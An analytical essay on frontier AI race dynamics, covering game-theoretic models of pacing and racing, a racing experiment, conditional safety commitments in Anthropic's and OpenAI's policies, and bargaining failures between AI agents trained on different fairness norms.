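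Faster safety work also makes pacing more attractive, because pacing firms give up less growth. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The unworried firm would then lose nothing by pacing, even though it thought the danger no greater than before. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing or at least do not hinder it. In this example, though, both firms racing from a tie would still be an equilibrium, so each firm would still need assurance that the other would pace.

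### When the firms place the threshold differently

Fudenberg and Koh's model has a single safety threshold, but firms with different safety standards may disagree about where it lies. In the same illustration, suppose both firms put the hazard at 0.9, but the lax firm places the threshold 0.1 higher than the strict firm does. The lax firm stays at its own threshold, so the frontier is permanently in the danger zone by the strict firm's standard. The strict firm could not change this by dropping back, because the lax firm sets the frontier.

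If the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, the strict firm expects a payoff of 0.294 from keeping level with the lax firm and at least 0.345 from racing. It therefore ends the restraint and races, because it believes it already faces the full risk and racing would at least earn it the profits.

The outcome is different if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance from the threshold. If the growth rate is set so that racing from the threshold is worth the same 0.345 as before, the strict firm expects 0.318 from keeping level with the lax firm and 0.291 from a joint race, so it tolerates the lax standard. A small difference between safety standards may therefore do little harm when danger builds up gradually but end cooperation when danger appears suddenly.

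### Pacing has to pay for each firm separately

As in the repeated release game, each firm can also pace until either of them stops, then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can last forever if and only if each firm does at least as well under joint pacing as under joint racing, at every capability level the two will reach. The proof requires that the hazard never exceed (1−*g*)α, which makes the threat to race credible.

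One firm's large gain cannot make up for another's small loss unless the first firm pays the second. The result also covers firms with different profits, so pacing can fail even when they agree about the danger. Suppose both put the hazard at 0.8 and the other numbers stay as before, except that the second firm's β is 0.2 instead of 1. This means the second firm loses little when its rival advances, perhaps because its customers cannot easily switch.

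| Firm | Both pace | Both race | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (β = 1) | 0.400 | 0.357 | Pacing |
| Second (β = 0.2) | 0.476 | 0.500 | Racing |

The first firm benefits from pacing partly because its rival stops taking its business. The second firm had little business to lose, so it gets less in return for its own restraint.

The condition applies at every future capability level, so firms cannot pace permanently if one of them will eventually do better by racing. Both can foresee when that firm would stop pacing.

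### Progress that rivals cannot see

A threat to race in response works only if a firm can see that its rival has sped up. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. During the lag, a firm can race while its rival still paces. By the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead of (1−*g*) times the lag, and it keeps that lead permanently if both race from then on.

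Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can last at any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Solving their condition with the same numbers as before and a constant hazard gives these limits.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
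| 1.2 | Any |

Disagreement therefore matters even between firms that both prefer pacing. Suppose one believes the hazard is 0.9, the other believes it is 0.6, and the lag is 0.3. The first firm would keep pacing, but the second would race in secret because it expects a payoff of 0.427 from doing so and 0.4 from pacing. Monitoring must be fast enough to deter the less worried firm, which may also be less willing to pay for it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the lag.

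Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar conclusion about states. They propose fitting AI chips with tamper-resistant hardware that could show whether a state was keeping to an agreement. A state keeps to the agreement if *W* × (1−*d*) × *p* is below 1, where *W* is how much the state values winning a race compared with continued cooperation, *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first state to defect wins. Faster detection lowers *p* towards one half.

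Suppose two states both set *W* at 2, but the first puts the chance of catastrophe, *d*, at one third and the second puts it at one tenth. If a defector has a 65% chance of winning, the first state stays in the agreement and the second leaves. If faster detection cuts that chance to 55%, both stay. Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that cooperation is stable no matter how slow detection is once *d* exceeds 1 − 1/*W*, not 1/*W* as they state. When *W* is 1.5, the correct threshold is one third rather than two thirds.

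Monitoring looks more powerful in Aarne and Petrie's model than in Fudenberg and Koh's. If *W* is below 2, instant detection would sustain the agreement even between states that saw no danger. Aarne and Petrie treat losing the race as no better than catastrophe, so such a state would rather cooperate than take an even chance of losing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race makes both firms richer until disaster strikes, so firms that see little danger have no reason to stop.

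Greater openness can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each choose once how much performance to give up for safety. If each can see how capable the other is, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. When the better performer is certain to win and the states are bitter rivals, a leader that is 0.45 ahead sets safety at 0.5, which means an even chance of avoiding disaster, while a leader that is only 0.09 ahead sets it at 0.1.

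Which effect dominates depends on how much a small advantage in performance affects who wins. In their main numerical example, openness is safer than secrecy when luck plays a large part in who wins, but more dangerous when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its own force. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But knowing about a rival's progress can also start a race. The launch of Sputnik showed the United States that the Soviet Union was close, and this set off the space race.

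The two models give different results partly because the players learn different things. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see each other's progress and can retaliate, whereas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn each other's strength before making a single choice. An inspector who reported only whether each firm was keeping to the agreed pace might provide much of the same deterrence as visible progress, without telling close rivals how close they were.

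### An experiment on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

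Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

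Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference, even though the equilibrium in their simplified version of the game changes from strategies that open with Unsafe at 60% to one that opens with Safe and then copies the rival at 90%. Participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which chose Unsafe more often than either of the other groups.

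The remaining findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after seeing their predictions fail. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regressions, a rival's Unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds of choosing Unsafe for a player who had just chosen Safe and was at an average position in the race. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

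The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the regression controlled for each player's first choice (*p* = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose it again.

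Both players in a pair faced the same known maximum risk, so the experiment doesn't directly test disagreement about danger. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so neither player had reason to fear the other's carelessness. In a closer test, a disaster would end the game for both players, and each would have different evidence about how likely a disaster was.

### More than two firms

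Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and researchers disagree about what happens when there are more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. In this model, when more firms divide the same total resources, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

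When the number of firms is high enough, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. The same article reports that a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. Restraint has no such effect in Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium, because the rival always races.

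Polborn's earlier model reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. He finds that recklessness is greatest with two, because relaxing safety slightly is less likely to decide the winner when there are many. His formula supports this only if the most reckless player would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. If it would gain more, three competitors can be worse than two.

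Disagreement about the danger adds a separate reason to worry about the number of firms. Suppose each firm has an independent 20% chance of believing that the hazard is too low to justify pacing. The chance that at least one firm believes this is 36% with two firms and 74% with six. If one such firm is enough to start a race among equally advanced firms, restraint becomes harder to maintain as more firms reach the frontier.

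Firms behind the frontier may also create danger, a possibility that Fudenberg and Koh leave out. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the race becomes more dangerous when the risk depends on the eventual loser's safety choices as well as the winner's. Each state then bears only part of the responsibility for preventing a disaster that would affect both.

### When losing is as bad as disaster

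In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of disaster restrains firms because even the firm that is behind has profits to protect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, describes a race in which the winner takes everything and the loser gives up its sovereignty. In such a race, the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out when a party compares moving now with waiting, because the party would suffer it whoever triggered the disaster. If so, persuading a party that the danger was greater would not make it slow down.

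Restraint is easier between less hostile rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if states are only moderately adversarial, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Parties can therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether to race, because they differ on what the loser would suffer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that building AGI first would let a state dominate all others. They also argue that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well as the loser, so the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma like the release game. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible because offers of cooperation and threats of retaliation can change the opponent's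 behavior.

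## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that would take a precaution only if its rivals did the same can write that condition into its promise. Such a conditional commitment spares a careful developer from taking the precaution alone and gives its rivals a reason to be careful too. It resembles the strategy in the repeated release game, where each party waits as long as the other does. But AI developers choose among many levels of precaution, measure them differently and see little of each other's work, whereas the parties in that game had only two actions and could see what the other had done.

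### How matching lowers a shared standard

Suppose A's own standard calls for precautions at level 8 on a scale of 0 to 10, and B's calls for level 5. Neither wants to take more care than its rival, so each adopts its own standard or the level it last saw its rival hold, whichever is lower. They review their levels in turn. A sees B at 5 and drops to 5. B stays at 5, so both settle at B's laxer standard.

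Errors in observing each other's safety levels push both parties lower. The table shows eight reviews with two such errors, first without a floor and then with a promise by A never to go below 4. Each cell lists A's level first and B's second.

| Review | What happens | No floor | A's floor at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 8, 5 | 8, 5 |
| 1 | A sees B correctly | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 2 | B sees A correctly | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
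| 3 | A sees B one level too low | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | B sees A correctly | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 5 | A sees B correctly | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 6 | B sees A one level too low | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| 7 | A sees B correctly | 3, 3 | 4, 3 |
| 8 | B sees A correctly | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Errors in the other direction do not fully make up for this. If both are at 5 and A sees B at 6, A moves up to 6, but B never goes above 5, so A comes back down at its next review. An upward error helps only after the pair has fallen. If at each review there is a 10% chance of reading the rival one level too low and a 10% chance of reading it one level too high, the pair's level moves over the whole range from 0 to 5 and averages about 2.5 in the long run. With A's floor at 4, both average about 4.5, because B copies A and so A's floor holds B up too.

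Companies probably tend to underestimate their rivals' precautions, because many security measures are secret and a rival that sees no precaution may assume there is none. Inviting an outside evaluator helps only partly. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If so, some of the information that rivals would need to match Anthropic's pace would also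 help them exceed it.

### When a difference looks like a breach

Game theorists have studied similar errors in repeated games between players using tit for tat, who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move. In the release game, they earn 3 each per round if neither makes a mistake. After a single mistaken release, they take turns retaliating until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both releasing. If both players occasionally do the opposite of what they intended, they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four outcomes, and their average payoff falls to 2. This holds however rare the mistakes are, provided the game lasts long enough.

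Nowak and Sigmund (1992) showed in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* that some forgiveness solves this problem. A party that releases once gains 1, but loses 3 in the next round if its partner retaliates. When another round is almost certain, retaliating against a third of releases is therefore just enough to deter them, and the partner can forgive the rest.

Forgiveness works less well when standards differ, because the apparent offence keeps recurring. Suppose B's rule allows it to release one model in five that A's rule would hold back. A retaliates by releasing a model that neither rule allows. B sees this as unprovoked and retaliates too. Under strict tit for tat, both eventually release in every round, because B's permitted releases keep starting new retaliation and nothing ends it. If each forgives two thirds of the other's releases, A releases in about 7% of rounds and B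 in about 22%. Both then release far less often, but A must keep tolerating releases that its own standard forbids.

When there are more than two parties, they also need to agree on whom to punish. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What Is Law?*, modelled a seller who deals with two buyers and may cheat either. A boycott by one buyer costs the seller too little to deter cheating, but a boycott by both would deter it. The buyers have different ideas of what counts as cheating, so neither can rely on the other to join a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the buyers need a common public classification of wrongs. Each buyer has reason to accept a classification that differs somewhat from its own view, because sharing one makes joint punishment possible.

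Suppose a developer gains 10 from a premature release, and each of two partners can reduce that gain by 6 if it stops sharing security information with the developer. Both partners must respond to deter the release. If each partner condemns 70% of such releases but they both condemn only 50%, the developer can still profit from the other half. A shared list of releases to punish that covered 65% would deter more of them, although each partner might sometimes have to punish a release that its own standard allowed. AI companies have no such list for applying the competitor clauses in their safety policies, so each judges its rivals by its own standard.

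### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pausing if the safeguards were not ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

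The promise to pause always had an exception. At first, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor advancing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened it to say that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund report that many people took the promise as binding despite it.

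On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

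The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is large at the threshold for automated research, where AI greatly speeds up the development of AI. Anthropic's own plan is to

- log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats,
- pursue ambitious security research,
- assess its models' alignment systematically, and
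- publish its findings and submit them to outside review.

The industry recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that their models could not make anyone, including a top-tier state or the company's own chief executive, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security that could stop state-backed thieves from stealing model weights. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommendation unilaterally.

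Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it promised to maintain them unconditionally. In terms of the earlier example, it fixed a floor at its current level and made the levels above it conditional. Anthropic has also met at least one of its targets early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, which it had planned to finish by January 2027.

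An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. In the table, which follows the policy, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated-research threshold.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
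| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

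Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could pause in other situations. Anthropic (2026) stated in its April notes on version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest. Anthropic may revise it again, since UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company is considering changes to preserve human control over frontier model development.

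### Which scenario applies now

The appendix became relevant on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the automated-research threshold. The policy says the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that Anthropic can "observe or expect", provided the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

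Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the filing does not specify which models these are, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when it expects it. The day before, the company had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. So it is unclear whether Anthropic "will imminently" have a highly capable model, as the first scenario requires.

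Even if it will, the first scenario probably does not apply. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Amodei also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was starting to build its successors across the industry. Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point.

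The second scenario, in which all the relevant competitors can contain catastrophic risk, probably does not apply either. Amodei's essay treats the Hugging Face hack as a warning to every frontier company, which suggests that some of them may not be able to contain it. One careless competitor would also be enough to break the condition.

The third scenario could apply to particular safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that monitoring reduced risk significantly more than Anthropic's own and cost Anthropic no more, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it, but would not have to delay a model in the meantime.

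On this evidence, none of the three scenarios requires Anthropic to delay. The appendix omits the case Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic's own company plan and some procedural duties still apply. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from rivals' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the risk report.

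Even so, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. In August, OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

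Rivals can respond to such restraint only if they can see it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. The blog's author believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in its filing would carry legal risk. But Anthropic both sets the dates and decides when its safety work is good enough to go ahead.

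### OpenAI's clause and its four conditions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause that works in the opposite direction from Anthropic's appendix. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to

1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed,
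2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment,
3. assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

The first condition guards against the observation errors that led both parties to lower their standards in the earlier example. The second lets others see that OpenAI has changed its requirements rather than secretly broken them. The fourth is meant to keep OpenAI's safeguards from falling below its rival's, though they still could if OpenAI underestimated the rival's safeguards.

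The protection the third condition gives depends on the kind of risk. Take the three parties from the earlier example, with precautions at 9, 9 and 3, and suppose one of the careful parties drops to 4. For a weakest-link risk, joint protection remains at 3 because the careless party is still the lowest, so the drop passes the third condition too. For an additive risk, average protection falls from 7 to 5.3, so the drop should fail. With a weakest-link risk, the second careful party could then drop to 4 for the same reason. Neither drop would reduce joint protection at the time, but together they would remove most of the benefit of persuading the careless party to improve. If it later rose to 9, joint protection would rise only to 4 instead of 9.

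The clause could also lead a developer to mistake a difference in standards for a breach. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity as one of its three main categories of dangerous capability, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026, it would not have crossed any cyber threshold of its own. OpenAI could still have considered this a high-risk release without comparable safeguards and relaxed its own requirements in response. Anthropic, having kept to its policy, might then have thought OpenAI had started the decline in standards.

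The clause may not last in its current form, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework on September 1 to classify Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Other companies have linked their precautions to their rivals' conduct less explicitly. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework stated that the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, included a test of whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. Under that test, a model counts as less dangerous if rivals have already released something similar.

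### Matching down and matching up

Anthropic's old exception and OpenAI's clause start from a high safety standard and let the company lower it when a rival is careless. Anthropic's second and third scenarios start from a lower standard and have the company raise it to match rivals. Williams and Freund regard this change of starting point as one of the main differences between Anthropic's old and new policies.

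The two designs lead to different safety levels only when a developer doesn't know how careful its rivals are. Suppose a developer's high level is 8 and its low level is 5, and it can tell what its rivals are doing only 40% of the time.

| What the developer can establish | Chance | Start at 8 and match down | Start at 5 and match up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are careful | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Rivals are careless | 20% | 5 | 5 |
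| Neither | 60% | 8 | 5 |
| Average | | 7.4 | 5.6 |

With these numbers, matching down gives more protection because the developer stays careful when in doubt, assuming it keeps its promise under pressure. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under its old policy. If the developer held level 8 in only half of the unclear cases and otherwise fell to 5, the average would be 6.5.

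With matching up, a misreading can never push the developer below its starting level, but somebody has to move first. If two developers both start at 5 and each will rise to 8 only on strong evidence that the other is already there, both stay at 5, even if both would prefer 8.

One party can break this deadlock by acting alone. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to its work, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI later made the same commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi judges that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised.

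*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Amodei claims that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this kind of influence a "race to the top". He gives no figures, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even so, losing recruits gives a rival a commercial reason to raise its standards, which a conditional promise alone does not.

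### Candour against lost trust

Critics and defenders of Anthropic's new policy largely agree that one developer cannot make the industry safe alone, but they disagree about whether the company should have withdrawn its promise to pause.

Williams and Freund consider three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its risks. They were critical at first but came to prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep.

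Holden Karnofsky, who led development of the new policy, defends it in a blog post. One of Anthropic's arguments is that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting it had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. In notes from February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a research threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

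Anthropic's declaration in November fits this argument, since the company admitted to crossing a threshold once doing so no longer risked triggering a pause. But the declaration is weak evidence, because Anthropic had also redefined the threshold, and because it came five days after METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

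Withdrawing the promise does harm mainly by reducing trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the promise in practice. But he argues that people had relied on the promise and that withdrawing it made later coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. In a second post, he describes the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time and advises readers not to treat it as a set of commitments.

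When one party loses trust in another, it can become less careful itself. In the earlier example, where a precaution costs each party 180, B would pay up to 200 for it if A is careful and up to 160 if not, so B takes the precaution only if it thinks A is at least 50% likely to do the same. If A withdraws a promise and B's confidence in A falls from 60% to 40%, B stops taking the precaution, even if A's conduct has not changed. A promise that A will probably break is also dangerous, because B may rely on it and pay for the precaution with little benefit.

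Other companies may also treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some work later in 2026, so the new policy did not end restraint across the industry. But they did so voluntarily, which does not show how either company would treat a commitment that was hard to keep.

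Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argue that if the company believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November call for binding legislation partly answers this criticism. The law would require safety testing and outside evaluators at every frontier company, and let regulators block dangerous training.

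A developer that refuses to slow down alone may also refuse to slow down with everyone else. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's October filing as making most of its proposed slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. But Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a full pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. In his response to the November essay, thezvi therefore asks Amodei whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, verified promises from every rival would still not settle which common rule to adopt.

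## When several fair rules compete

Developers may all want a common testing rule and trust each other to follow it, yet fail to adopt one because each has a good reason to prefer a different rule. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives pandemic preparedness as an example of the same problem between states. Countries would gain from investing in it together, but they must first agree on a fair enough way to divide the cost. This is difficult because the expected harm and the ability to pay differ between countries and are hard to estimate.

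In the release game, a prisoner's dilemma, everyone knew what cooperating meant and the danger was cheating. Here the parties can cooperate in several ways, and no party gains by departing from a rule once the others follow it, so penalties for cheating don't help.

### One game, two fair answers

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "bargaining problem" for a game with several efficient equilibria that the parties rank differently. An equilibrium is efficient if no other outcome is better for one party without being worse for another. In the paper's main example, one equilibrium gives the players payoffs of 4 and 1, the other gives them 2 each, and both players get nothing if their choices don't match.

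Suppose developers A and B must choose between a full outside test and a short one. A sells mostly to banks and hospitals, which value the full test, so that rule is worth 4 to A. It is worth only 1 to B, because the test's cost uses up most of the benefit. The short test is worth 2 to each. If they follow different rules, customers and regulators can't compare the results, and neither developer gains anything.

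A welfare function is a formula that scores an outcome by how good it is for all the parties together. Three common ones are the sum of the payoffs, the payoff of the worse-off party, and the product of the payoffs (the Nash welfare function, named after the mathematician John Nash).

| Outcome | A | B | Total | Worse-off party | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
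| Short test | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin toss between them | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Each function picks a different outcome. A can defend the full test because it does the most good overall, and B can defend the short test because it leaves nobody badly off. This is a normative disagreement, a dispute over which of several mutually beneficial rules is fair. Better evidence about the danger would not settle it, since A and B already agree on every number in the table.

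In practice, the two companies might also disagree on the numbers. Adding their payoffs requires a common unit for their gains. If B's gains counted three times as heavily, the short test would have the larger total, 8 against 7. Multiplying the payoffs doesn't require a common unit, because rescaling one company's gains never changes which outcome has the highest product.

Fairness rules out some proposals. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the players' names doesn't change its result. If one equilibrium gave the two players payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial function would select the second, even though the second player prefers it. Symmetric games are also easy to settle. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 in one equilibrium and 2 and 3 in the other, every impartial function would select a fair coin toss. Reasonable parties have trouble agreeing when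 the game is moderately asymmetric, which seems likely when a common rule burdens some developers more than others.

### What happened when AI agents followed different norms

Stastny and colleagues trained AI agents in four games. Two were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate: a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin game, in which agents collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. The other two, a repeated version of the game above and a modified coin game, were lopsided bargaining problems.

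The researchers trained agents with two learning methods. With the first, LOLA, each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. With the second, a form of tit for tat called amTFT, each agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes a partner for defecting. After training, the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, much as two companies might deploy negotiating systems that had not been trained together.

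Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the social dilemmas. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same welfare function, and much worse if they followed different ones.

In the modified coin game, the agents can take some coins only together, and these coins benefit one agent more than the other. Always taking the shared coins produces the largest total. A norm that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin of its own. The table gives the scores of the tit-for-tat agents, where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two norms.

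| First agent's norm | Second agent: largest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation nearly collapsed, to 0.12, in one of the two pairings with different norms. Some agents mistook a partner's fair-minded move for cheating and punished it, as the two developers did when B's rule allowed releases that A's forbade. Cooperation was 0.92 in the other mixed pairing, probably because each agent's norm favoured its partner, so neither did anything the other would punish. If so, different ideas of fairness do the most damage when each party holds the one that favours itself.

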